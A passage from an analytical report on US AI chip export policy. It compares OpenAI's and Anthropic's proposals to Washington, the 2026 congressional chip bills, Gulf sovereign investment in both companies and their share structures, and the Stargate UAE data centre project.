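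Lehane wrote on his first page that American AI built on democratic principles had to prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). Anthropic mostly kept the word "authoritarian" out of its filings. Lehane also wanted people to have "freedom of intelligence", meaning protection from both autocratic powers and "layers of laws and bureaucracy".

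Lehane used the same contrast to support requests that had little to do with chips. OpenAI wanted the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws and to let them train models on copyrighted material, and he argued that China would gain an advantage if either request were refused. Nearly every organisation that wrote to the White House about the plan worried about China's progress, according to Just Security's *US AI Action Plan*, so the theme alone is little evidence of OpenAI's motives, and the details of its export scheme are more informative.

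### New tests for the three tiers

The diffusion rule had used the middle tier for every country left over from the other two. OpenAI gave each tier its own test:

- top tier: American allies, and countries that commit to "democratic AI principles" and present a relatively low risk of diversion;
- middle tier: only countries with a history of failing to stop controlled chips or other American technology from reaching the bottom tier;
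- bottom tier: China and a small group of countries aligned with the CCP.

Poland and the Baltic states would presumably have moved up, which would have removed the resentment CSIS expected from them. Lehane was less exact about the bottom tier. A few pages later he described it as China and any other country under a US arms embargo, which includes some countries with no particular tie to China.

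Lehane asked the government to "eliminate country caps on compute" and listed this among the steps for the top tier. The eighteen allies in that tier already had no caps, so the request mattered for countries that would move up. It may also have applied to the middle tier, because Lehane introduced his measures for that tier as coming "in addition to the steps above". Read literally, that would have removed the caps for every country outside the bottom tier.

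Under OpenAI's proposal, a company in the middle tier could have imported advanced chips if it met the top tier's security requirements and added two more layers of protection against diversion. These were extra corporate governance controls and technology such as hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into a chip that might, for example, report its location. Under the diffusion rule, an Abu Dhabi company that wanted 200,000 H100s would have had to wait until 2026 for half of them. OpenAI's proposal would apparently have let it import them all as soon as it met the requirements.

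Lehane wanted to keep the existing controls on China and suggested extending them to chips for large-scale inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests) and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and developers train it on how well each one scored, so it also requires a lot of inference. Lehane did not name a chip, but his description fits Nvidia's H20, which was better suited to inference than to conventional training and which the administration restricted the following month. OpenAI's March 2025 request on China was about as strict as Anthropic's.

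### Commercial diplomacy

Lehane thought export policy should keep technology from China and also make sure the United States was "winning diffusion", by which he meant getting as much of the world as possible to build on American AI.

Lehane explained the aim with two terms from investor pitches. The total addressable market is everyone who could conceivably buy a product, which for American AI he defined as the whole world except China and its few allies. The serviceable addressable market is the part a seller can realistically reach, which he defined as the countries that would prefer to build on "democratic rails". He wanted Washington to help as many of those countries as possible to commit.

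Lehane called the method "commercial diplomacy". The government would use its influence abroad to increase American AI companies' market share. It would encourage cross-border investment, represent American companies in technical standards bodies, and urge foreign regulators to adopt "pro-growth" rules. It would also coordinate a worldwide ban on Huawei chips and other AI infrastructure aligned with the CCP. In the middle tier of countries, it would use demand for American AI to attract investment to the United States and get buyers to improve their security. In remarks to the press that month, he described exports and the American lead "as an incentive and leverage, you know, to win the world", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*.

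OpenAI argued, much as Nvidia and Oracle did, that countries that could not buy American technology would buy Chinese technology. Lehane expected Beijing to spread its AI through the Belt and Road programme of infrastructure projects abroad, as it had spread Huawei's equipment, and to coerce countries that needed the money. He pointed to DeepSeek, whose models were free to use. The argument was stronger for models than for chips, because China could give away as many copies of a model as it liked but, as Biden's officials had pointed out, had few advanced chips to export.

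OpenAI would also have gained directly, because it sells AI services and every country that builds on American AI is a possible customer. It did not offer ChatGPT in China, so strict controls there did not reduce its sales.

Lehane applied the same reasoning to foreign money, writing that hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide were waiting to go into AI infrastructure and would flow to projects shaped by the CCP if the United States was slow. He proposed a "Compact for AI", in which allies and partner nations would ease access to capital and supply chains and agree on common standards for protecting data centres. He did not name the partners, but the Gulf's sovereign wealth funds were among the few investors with money on that scale.

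### What host countries would have to accept

OpenAI listed three principles of democratic AI. Two concern economic freedom: a free market, and freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, within common-sense safety standards. The third is that governments should not use AI "to amass power and control their citizens" or to intimidate other countries.

OpenAI's third principle is a test of how a government behaves at home. Anthropic proposed nothing like it to the Commerce Department in April 2025. The diffusion rule did include an assurance about human rights, but it applied to the company seeking special status rather than to the state.

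Lehane also listed security requirements that Washington could impose on data centres in top-tier countries:

- no relationships with the military or intelligence services of bottom-tier countries;
- no use of the data centre for military or intelligence missions on behalf of those countries "or human rights violators";
- no Chinese equipment, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, and no Chinese models that endanger privacy or security;
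- corporate control by companies with headquarters in the top tier;
- regularly updated safeguards for networks, staff and model weights.

If the phrase about human rights violators covers the host's own government, an American-equipped data centre could not serve the intelligence services of a state that abuses its people. But Lehane did not define a violator or say who would decide. He also did not mention police surveillance or censorship, which a government can carry out without calling them intelligence missions. He presented the list as a way to protect American intellectual property, and he wrote that the requirements "could" include these items.

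### Where an autocracy would fit

Lehane's tiers do not clearly place a hereditary monarchy that holds no meaningful elections, is under no arms embargo, and has never let a controlled chip reach China. It does not belong in the bottom tier, or in the middle tier, which Lehane limited to countries with a record of diversion. His statements conflict on whether it could enter the top tier.

In one, a country qualifies by "deploying AI systems in ways that promote more freedoms for their citizens". A monarchy that uses AI to watch its critics would fail that test and have no tier. Elsewhere he asked only that countries commit to deploying AI in line with democratic principles "set out by the US government". Under that wording, the monarchy could sign a declaration and buy unlimited chips, and what it had to sign would depend on who was in the White House. He also wrote that the top tier should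 include American allies "as well as" countries committed to the principles, so a monarchy that Washington regarded as an ally might not have to promise anything.

Lehane gave the export scheme about three pages, and BIS would have had to settle many such details before turning it into a rule. But the case the scheme left out, an autocracy that cooperates with Washington and keeps its chips secure, is not rare. The Gulf monarchies want Washington to see them this way, and OpenAI announced its data centre project in the UAE ten weeks later. The diffusion rule did not have this gap, because its middle tier covered every country that fitted nowhere else.

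OpenAI's scheme also had no procedure for moving a country down a tier if it broke its commitment after the chips had arrived. Lehane asked for a transparent process only for deciding when a middle-tier country was ready to move up.

### The two companies' requests compared

Both companies wanted to keep advanced chips from China. They disagreed about almost everyone else.

| | OpenAI, March 2025 | Anthropic, April 2025 |
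|---|---|---|
| National caps | Remove them, at least in the top tier | Keep them |
| Middle tier | Only countries with a record of diversion | Keep the rule's broad middle tier and lower the threshold for licence-free orders |
| Offshoring | No warning about it; data centres abroad help to spread American AI | A threat to national security and American industry |
| Tests applied to hosts | Alliance with the US or a commitment to democratic AI principles; low risk of diversion; secure data centres | For very large data centres in high-risk countries: aligned export controls, safeguards against smuggling and remote use, no work with the Chinese military |

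On paper, OpenAI asked more of host governments in how they treat their own people, while Anthropic asked for tighter limits on the number of chips. A cap limits how much computing power a buyer can misuse even if the buyer is lying about its intentions, whereas a commitment works only if somebody checks it and is prepared to cut off supply. OpenAI proposed giving up the caps without saying who would check the commitments.

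Amodei had moved closer to OpenAI's idea by June 2026, when he proposed a coalition of democracies similar to OpenAI's top tier. His conditions were more specific, though, particularly on autonomous weapons.

### Altman on the diffusion rule and on whether controls work

The evidence of OpenAI's position after March 2025 is much thinner than the evidence about Anthropic. It consists mostly of short remarks, single lines in longer documents, and reports that rely on unnamed sources.

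Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. The administration's plans to rescind the diffusion rule were already public, and it formally announced them a few days later. Altman applauded the plans, as did the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, and Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, according to The Standard's *AI execs say US must increase exports improve infrastructure to beat China*. Anthropic had asked the government the week before to keep the rule, and PBS's *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing* named the company as a supporter of the rule.

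In March OpenAI (2025) had described its request as "updates to the AI diffusion rule". Altman's applause went further than the request but did not contradict it outright. The administration was promising a replacement, and OpenAI could hope that the new rule would resemble its proposal, but no such rule followed.

In his prepared statement, included in the Senate Commerce Committee's record of the hearing, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Altman wrote that AI led by the United States and based on democratic values had to win out over an authoritarian version. He did not mention export controls. He described a new programme, OpenAI for Countries, under which the company would help governments to build data centres and support local start-ups. In exchange, those governments would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project in the United States. Lehane had asked Washington in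 March to trade access to American AI for investment, and by May OpenAI was offering other governments that trade itself.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also wanted American chips to spread widely. But she said that "export controls are not a trade strategy", and that buyers should have to show that no chips were reaching China. OpenAI's position was therefore close to what senators of both parties already wanted, and carried little political risk.

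In a note on security for the new programme, OpenAI wrote that it was working with US export control officials. It promised to approve everyone who gained access to its models and to assess the risks before deploying a new model. It offered partner countries an alternative to authoritarian AI, which it said governments would use "to consolidate power". But the note's commitments concern model security and deployment risks, and OpenAI did not require partners to follow its March principle about governments controlling their citizens.

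The White House published its AI Action Plan that July. *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a legal analysis, describes a strategy of using export controls to make the United States dominant in AI and to constrain China. OpenAI had recommended roughly the same strategy, but chip companies and leading senators had wanted much the same, so the overlap is poor evidence that OpenAI influenced the plan.

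Altman expressed doubts about the controls themselves in August, soon after the administration decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. At a dinner in San Francisco, he told reporters he was worried about China, but his instinct was that export controls "don't work" (Buntz, 2025, *Altman warns U.S. AI lead slipping to China*). He thought tightening them would not be enough to slow Beijing.

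Five months earlier, OpenAI had asked for strict controls and suggested extending them. Altman did not call for repeal, and he could have supported the controls while doubting that they would achieve much, but he was disputing the main reason for having them. Amodei had the same evidence about DeepSeek and Huawei and concluded that a delay of a few years would be enough to justify the controls.

### OpenAI and the chip bills of 2026

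While Amodei was publicly attacking the sale of H200 chips to China in January 2026, OpenAI's public position was softening. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) traces the change through the company's documents. In March 2025, OpenAI supported "strict export controls" on China. That October, it wrote to the White House with a narrow request to relax certain export rules for safety testing. In June 2026, it proposed a framework for federal AI policy that included a single line calling on the government to "strengthen export controls" and did not name China.

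*Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July Altman again presented the AI race as a contest between democracies and authoritarians. *OpenAI exec is 'cautiously optimistic' about the US working with China* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that in September an OpenAI executive was "cautiously optimistic" about the two countries working together on AI and called communication a "starting place". That is not a change of position on chips, since a government can negotiate with a rival and still refuse to sell it chips.

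Congress was considering several bills to tighten the controls. By mid-July, three of them were set to go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Supporters planned a push after the November elections and were counting on OpenAI's help.

Congressional aides and lobbyists told Politico that by October OpenAI had stopped pressing for limits on chip sales to China. One aide said that the company's officials had once been on the same side but that their position had become "a bit more fuzzy". A lobbyist said the position had changed because nobody wanted to challenge the president at that moment. Anthropic, meanwhile, backed several of the bills to limit sales, and in September it left a major technology trade group that was trying to weaken the bills.

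Stan, who relayed the Politico report but could not confirm it, also pointed to OpenAI's ties with Nvidia, which opposed the bills. Nvidia had completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February. In August it had agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase of an Ohio data centre that OpenAI will lease, where Nvidia will be the only chip supplier. These ties gave OpenAI a reason to stay quiet, but they are not enough to explain its silence, because Nvidia is also a major investor in Anthropic, which kept lobbying against Nvidia's wishes. OpenAI was not avoiding every disagreement with the administration either, since in June it had departed from the White House's position on AI safety (Farrell, 2026, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*).

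In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Lawmakers of both parties called for tougher restrictions, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said a consensus was developing, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). By 13 November, OpenAI was supporting the effort in Congress to restrict China's access to AI chips, according to Seyfferth's *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

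That was about three weeks after Politico described OpenAI as silent. The company may have waited until it was safe to support the bills, or the unnamed aides and lobbyists, who wanted a louder ally, may have exaggerated its retreat. The public evidence does not show which.

How much the new support commits OpenAI to depends on the bill. Reuters listed four that lawmakers were pressing:

- the Chip Security Act would make companies track the location of advanced chips;
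- the MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China;
- the Remote Access Security Act would help the Commerce Department to stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad;
- the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over chip exports.

Two of these bills are close to what OpenAI suggested in March 2025, when Lehane proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms against diversion and wider controls on the components used to make AI chips. Support for the AI Overwatch Act would be a bigger step, because that bill would limit the president's freedom to approve sales. As Reuters describes them, all four bills are meant to keep technology from China, and none would require a country that buys American chips to meet OpenAI's principle on controlling citizens.

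## Gulf investment in the two companies

Anthropic and OpenAI were both raising money in the Gulf while telling the US government who should get chips. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, owns shares in both companies and in their rival xAI. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) has invested in Anthropic at least three times. *How Anthropic co-founders and investors are expected to make billions* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Damac Properties, a UAE-based developer, was another early Anthropic investor.

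Abu Dhabi created MGX largely for deals like these. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) traces the idea to 2023, when ChatGPT had just set off a race to dominate AI, and reports that MGX wants to manage more than $100 billion. MGX's first fund closed with $49 billion in commitments, according to Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026).

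### The Saudi refusal and FTX's shares

In 2024 Anthropic turned down Saudi investment on national security grounds, according to a CNBC report cited in Kurko's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (2025). That same year an Emirati firm became a shareholder by buying shares from the bankruptcy estate of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had invested in Anthropic in 2021. The estate held roughly 8 per cent of Anthropic, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the reported price of that stake at $884 million.

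Kurko writes that a UAE investment firm bought FTX's stake in Anthropic, though he mistakenly describes it as Anthropic's stake in FTX. Augment mentions several institutional buyers, so the Emirati firm may have bought only part of the stake. The proceeds went to FTX's estate, not to Anthropic, so the sale is poor evidence that Anthropic was willing to take Emirati money in 2024.

MGX may have invested that year too. UAE Perspectives' *MGX Co-Leads $30 Billion Anthropic Funding Round* (2026) dates MGX's first investment in Anthropic to 2024, but it is unclear whether it bought some of FTX's shares or made a separate deal. If the date is right, MGX, an Emirati state-backed fund, already owned part of Anthropic when Amodei told his staff the company would seek Gulf money.

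### Amodei's memo of July 2025

The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that Amodei announced in a Slack message, obtained by WIRED, that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He accepted that this would "enrich dictators", called it "a real downside" and said he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought it would be hard to run a company on the principle that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success".

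Amodei's main reason for seeking Gulf investment was the amount of money available. He estimated that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and thought it would be substantially harder for Anthropic to stay at the frontier without it. Anthropic's competitors were already raising money there. A UAE state-owned investor had backed OpenAI's Stargate project in January 2025, and Altman had accompanied President Trump on his Gulf tour in May. Kurko notes that Anthropic was not in the party.

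Amodei partly blamed Washington, writing that the United States had failed to prevent a "race to the bottom" in which AI companies gained an advantage by "getting deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East". If every American company had refused Gulf investment, none would have fallen behind the others by doing so. Because some had not, he thought Anthropic would be at a disadvantage if it refused alone. This collective action problem helps explain how a company could want stricter rules for everyone and still decline to follow them alone.

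Amodei wanted any investment to be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so that it gave the investors no leverage over Anthropic. Tangermann reports in *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic* that Amodei still opposed building data centres in the region, because he thought it dangerous to give authoritarian governments key AI hardware. He was happy to sell Anthropic's services there, and called this a "pure positive" as long as the company built no data centres there and enforced its usage policy.

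He was less confident that the investment would stay purely financial. He wrote that an investor that might join later rounds would have "some soft power", which would make its requests harder to resist. He also worried that Anthropic might not get the largest investments "without agreeing to some of these other things".

Amodei expected accusations of hypocrisy and complained that the media were always looking for it. Kurko called the memo an "about-face", which it was compared with the 2024 refusal. But Amodei named the UAE and Qatar, not Saudi Arabia, and the Gulf state investors known to have joined since are Emirati and Qatari, so Anthropic may still be refusing Saudi money.

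### Anthropic's rounds with Gulf investors

QIA invested in Anthropic about six weeks after the memo leaked. QIA (2025) announced that it had joined Anthropic's $13 billion round, but the size of its stake was not disclosed, according to bne IntelliNews' *Qatar backs AI firm Anthropic in $13bn Series F* (2025). Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that QIA then joined Anthropic's two private rounds of 2026.

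MGX took a more prominent part. In February 2026 Anthropic named it a co-leader of a $30 billion round (Combs, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding*). The main leaders were GIC, a Singaporean state fund, and the American investor Coatue. In May Anthropic listed MGX among the "significant investors" in a $65 billion round, but not among the firms that led it. In a social media post that The National (2026) quoted, MGX said it was excited to support Anthropic's safety research and expansion. It bought more shares when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November.

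| Date | Total raised | Valuation | Gulf state investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | QIA |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX, QIA |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX, QIA |
| November 2026 (stock market listing) | $107 billion, before the underwriters' extra shares | $1.5 trillion | MGX |

Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) gives the best indication of what a Gulf fund paid. Two days before the February announcement, unnamed people told Bloomberg that MGX was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, which would have been at most about 3 per cent of the round. If the other Gulf investments were similar in size, most of the $108 billion that Anthropic raised in its three private rounds after the memo came from elsewhere. Amodei couldn't have known in July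 2025 that other investors would put in so much, but Gulf money seems to have mattered less than he expected.

### How much MGX owns

MGX has not published the size of its stake in Anthropic. Varghese reports that MGX told Bloomberg its unrealised gain was about $20 billion when Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November. A stake must be worth at least as much as the gain on it, so MGX held at least about 206 million shares.

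The total number of shares follows from Amazon's holding. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, gives it as 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6 per cent, which implies about 13.3 billion shares in all. MGX therefore owned at least 1.5 per cent of Anthropic. If it had paid half the closing price on average, it would have needed twice as many shares to make the same gain, and would have owned about 3 per cent. (At the offer price of $83, 13.3 billion shares come to $1.1 trillion. The reported valuation of $1.5 trillion presumably includes shares that employees and lenders can still claim.)

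The gain also suggests that MGX invested early. Anthropic's valuation rose by a factor of about 4.6 between the February round and the close on 19 November, so even $900 million invested in February would have gained only a little over $3 billion. MGX would have had to invest about $20 billion in May to gain the rest, nearly a third of that round, but Anthropic did not list MGX among the round's leaders. MGX more likely had a large stake before February, which fits the reported investment in 2024.

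Amodei had conceded that Gulf rulers would profit, and they have made large gains on paper. Some of the $20 billion may belong to outside investors in MGX's funds, and the amount changes with the share price, which fell to $88.91 the next day.

Biddle's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) criticizes Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper for warning about authoritarian governments without mentioning that one of them owns part of the company. Biddle says Anthropic seldom acknowledges this. Anthropic named MGX when it announced its February and May funding rounds, but its policy papers do not mention the stake.

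### What a shareholder can do with a small stake

A shareholder's most basic right is to a share of the company's value. Early investors' percentage often falls as the company issues new shares, which is called dilution. A hypothetical fund that owned 1 per cent of Anthropic after the September 2025 round would have held a stake worth $1.83 billion. The February investors paid $30 billion for new shares at a valuation of $380 billion, including their cash, so they received 7.9 per cent of the company. This would have reduced the fund's stake to 0.92 per cent, and the May round would have reduced it to 0.86 per cent.

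The fund's smaller stake would have been worth far more, because 0.86 per cent of $965 billion is about $8.3 billion. To stay at 1 per cent, it would have had to buy 1 per cent of each round, for $300 million in February and $650 million in May. Many investors in private companies negotiate a right to do this. The "hundreds of millions" that MGX was discussing in February is about what an investor with 1 to 3 per cent would have needed to keep its share.

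Profit can come without any say in the company. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it lists its shares, Anthropic separates the two by creating several classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share, 49.9 per cent of the general vote in total | Yes |
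| N | Mainly strategic business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | No |
| T | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

Anthropic set up the trust to help balance profit against the company's stated public purpose. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Employees also receive Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters.

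Anthropic has not disclosed which class of shares MGX and QIA hold. Both are financial investors, and MGX bought in the public offering, where Anthropic sold Class A shares, so MGX presumably has at least some votes. Amazon and Google together own about 3.7 billion nonvoting shares, which leaves at most 9.6 billion in Class A. If all of MGX's minimum of 206 million shares were Class A, it would have about 2.1 per cent of that class. Class A has 49.9 per cent of the general vote, so MGX would have just over 1 per cent of that vote, or a little over 2 per cent if it held twice as many shares.

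Even this overstates the Gulf funds' power over Anthropic's board. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the general vote fills only three of the seven seats and that the founders' single share has a majority of that vote. Their candidates would therefore win even if every Class A shareholder voted against them. The trust chooses the other four directors, although one of those seats requires an additional approval. The founders do not need the Gulf funds to overrule the trust either, because they can do so with the employees' support (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

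Anthropic created the founders' share only when it went public, and the trust has been able to elect a majority of the board since February 2026. Before then, investors' votes may have counted for more. No Gulf fund is known to have had a seat on Anthropic's board.

Information is another benefit. Investors in private companies often negotiate access to financial results and forecasts, and some send an observer to board meetings. This would be especially useful to MGX, because it owns parts of three competing AI developers and its chairman advises the UAE government on security. It is not publicly known whether MGX or QIA ever had such rights. Now that Anthropic is listed, it has to publish its main results, so this access is worth less. Access to unreleased models or research plans would still be valuable, but there is no evidence that Anthropic offered it.

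The filing is also of limited use for tracing the funds. Allocations, a company that administers investment funds, points out that a prospectus has to name only officers, directors and holders of 5 per cent or more. A Gulf fund could therefore own tens of billions of dollars of Anthropic's stock without being named.

### Influence through contracts and future money

Google has no votes in Anthropic, but it has considerable influence over its financing. It can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. AMD promised to buy up to $5 billion of stock in stages, as Anthropic received and deployed its chips. Terms like these let an investor reward or delay a company without a shareholder vote. Zinner rightly cautions that a contractual right does not prove that a supplier has used it to apply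 pressure.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its conflicts of interest with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". These companies rent chips to Anthropic and sell its models. Neither MGX nor QIA is known to have a contract of that kind with Anthropic, so they seem much less able to influence it through such deals.

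Amodei himself worried about future investment. A company that hopes for more money from an investor has a reason to avoid offending that investor, even without a threat. The pattern he described then developed, with QIA investing three times and MGX, which already held shares, buying more in February, May and November 2026.

This kind of influence is stronger the more a company needs the next investment and the harder it would be to find the money elsewhere. Anthropic needs a lot of money over the long term. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in the October filing, and Zinner puts the company's total commitments at roughly $900 billion.

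Anthropic's financial position over the next year is comfortable, though. Mowshowitz calculated in October that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It expects to keep about $117 billion more from the listing and the accompanying private share sale. About $70.7 billion of its commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, which is less than a third of that combined cash. A listed company can also sell new shares to the public, which makes any single investor easier to replace. MGX therefore has less soft power over Anthropic now than it would have had in July 2025.

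Going public makes it harder to keep Gulf governments from investing in Anthropic. The company could choose its investors in a private round, but now a fund can buy shares on the Nasdaq without its approval.

Little in the public record suggests that the investors have changed Anthropic's policy. Anthropic kept lobbying for controls on China. In June 2026, days after the round with MGX and QIA, Amodei proposed making access to chips depend partly on how governments treat their own people, a condition the UAE would struggle to meet. This is fairly good evidence that Gulf investment had not stopped him from arguing for the principle in public. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic would have criticised the UAE by name if MGX were not a shareholder, because the soft power Amodei feared would mostly lead the company to leave things unsaid.

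### MGX and OpenAI

OpenAI has taken money from Abu Dhabi more often than Anthropic has, and without agonising over it in public. MGX co-led the $122 billion round that OpenAI completed in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Varghese counts this as MGX's fifth follow-on investment in the company, which would make six investments in all. The size of MGX's stake in OpenAI, as in Anthropic, is not public.

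MGX also put equity into the US Stargate project, alongside OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and Oracle. This gives it an interest in the infrastructure that OpenAI relies on, separate from its shares in OpenAI. The data centres are in the United States and under American law, so the investment brings Emirati money into the country without sending chips to the Gulf. Tangermann wrote in July 2025 that the project was struggling to get started. Anthropic has no publicly known joint venture with MGX comparable to Stargate.

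OpenAI sought money from Abu Dhabi again in the autumn of 2026. On 5 October, Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*, relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking $30 billion and that MGX was discussing a syndicate of UAE funds that could supply up to $10 billion of it. The American asset manager BlackRock was also in talks. OpenAI and BlackRock declined to comment, and MGX did not respond.

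About three weeks later, the deal seemed close. *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round* (Wheatley, 2026) described it as a way to fund OpenAI until it listed its shares. But on 3 November, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) still described Gulf funds as reportedly in discussions, now about a round of $20 billion to $30 billion. The terms were not public, and it is not clear whether the funds had committed any money.

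OpenAI was asking for a valuation of $1.4 trillion before the new money, or $1.43 trillion with it. At that price, $10 billion would buy the UAE funds 0.7 per cent of the company. If the full $30 billion came in, existing shareholders' percentage stakes would shrink by about 2 per cent of their previous size, compared with 14 per cent in the March round. MGX's existing stake would shrink too, unless it bought enough of the new shares to make up for it.

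A fund with less than 1 per cent of OpenAI would probably have even less voting influence than its stake suggests, because OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring gave its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, the power to appoint the company's directors. Much less is known about OpenAI's shareholder agreements than about Anthropic's, partly because OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027 at the earliest and has not had to publish a prospectus.

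The UAE funds would have influence because they would supply up to a third of the round. If they withdrew, OpenAI would need to find $10 billion elsewhere, and it cannot raise money on the stock market, as Anthropic did, until it goes public. This makes OpenAI more exposed to the soft power that Amodei described.

The way OpenAI ran the round, however, suggests that it did not badly need Emirati money. Normally investors propose terms and a lead investor negotiates the price, but OpenAI had set the price itself and had not chosen a lead. A company that badly needed the money would have found it hard to present its valuation as fixed. OpenAI's existing investors Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz had also held talks about taking part, as had the University of California's endowment.

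OpenAI was negotiating for business in Abu Dhabi at the same time. Lee reports that it signed agreements on energy, investment and public services with parties including the Abu Dhabi government and sovereign investment institutions. Nothing published shows that the funding depended on those agreements or the other way round. But Abu Dhabi's rulers control both the funds and the government, so OpenAI was seeking investment and business from the same people. Amodei had told his staff he wanted to keep Anthropic's Gulf investment separate from any such "other things", and had admitted that this might limit how much it could raise.

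## Data centres and government services in the Gulf

In July 2025, Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek Gulf money but that he still opposed building data centres there. He relied on the distinction between owning part of an AI company and hosting its computers. A fund with a 1 per cent stake can sell its shares, vote them or decline to buy more, but a state with the company's computers on its territory also controls the power supply, the courts and the police. OpenAI has accepted both Gulf money and Gulf data centres, and in November 2026 it also agreed to deploy its models within Abu Dhabi's government.

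### What a host state gains

The host government exercises this power day to day through administrative decisions. A data centre needs land, a grid connection, import clearance for its equipment and visas for its engineers, and the government can speed up or delay any of them. The company cannot easily leave, because a site with hundreds of megawatts of power takes years to replace and its customers may depend on it in the meantime. An investor is easier to replace, since the company can sell shares to someone else. The government can use the company's dependence on the site to ask for things outside the contract, such as a lenient reading of the company's usage policy.

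A government could also seize the data centre, which is the risk Amodei described in his January 2026 essay. It would get the chips at once and could use them to train new models or run open ones, which anyone can download. It would not necessarily get the company's own model, because a developer can encrypt the weights, let only approved chips decrypt them, and keep the keys in another country. If that protection failed, the government could run its copy of the model for any purpose, and the company could not switch it off. An insider who copied the weights could hand over the model without any seizure.

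If a host government seized a data centre, Washington could stop supplying chips, spare parts and software, and the seized chips would lose much of their value within a few years. The Financial Times column *The US government has most to gain from 'OpenAI for countries'* points to the leverage Washington would have if it could turn off AI in other countries. A host that wants to keep buying American chips therefore has good reason not to seize the data centre. The risk of seizure is greater in a crisis, or if the rulers decide they already have enough chips.

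How much the host country gains also depends on what the company does there. Training a model there puts the most at risk, because the weights, the training methods and a very large cluster of chips stay in the country for months. Running a finished model there requires a copy of the weights and enough chips to answer users' requests. The state's agencies can then process large volumes of sensitive data without sending it abroad.

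If the company only sells access to models running abroad, the host country gets no chips or weights, and the company can cut off customers who break its rules. This protects the company's technology much better than it protects the host country's citizens. Unless its own secrecy rules forbid it, a security agency can send intercepted messages to a model in Virginia as easily as to one in Abu Dhabi, and the company can't stop the agency until it notices.

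### Stargate UAE

OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE in May 2025, a week after President Trump visited the UAE. It is a one-gigawatt cluster within a planned five-gigawatt campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42 leads the project under a technology agreement between the U.S. and UAE governments.

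G42 is putting up the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster with Nvidia's GB300 systems, according to Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025), which a think tank researcher wrote after a trip sponsored by the UAE embassy, describes OpenAI as the "anchor tenant", or main customer. The published terms do not make clear who will own the chips or how much of the gigawatt OpenAI will use. Some of the capacity is for the UAE itself. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models.

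The first stage is 200 megawatts. If each GB300 chip and its share of the supporting equipment draws about 2 kilowatts, that is enough for roughly 100,000 chips. Together they would have the computing power of about 380,000 H100s, more than seven times the basic allowance that the diffusion rule would have given the whole country.

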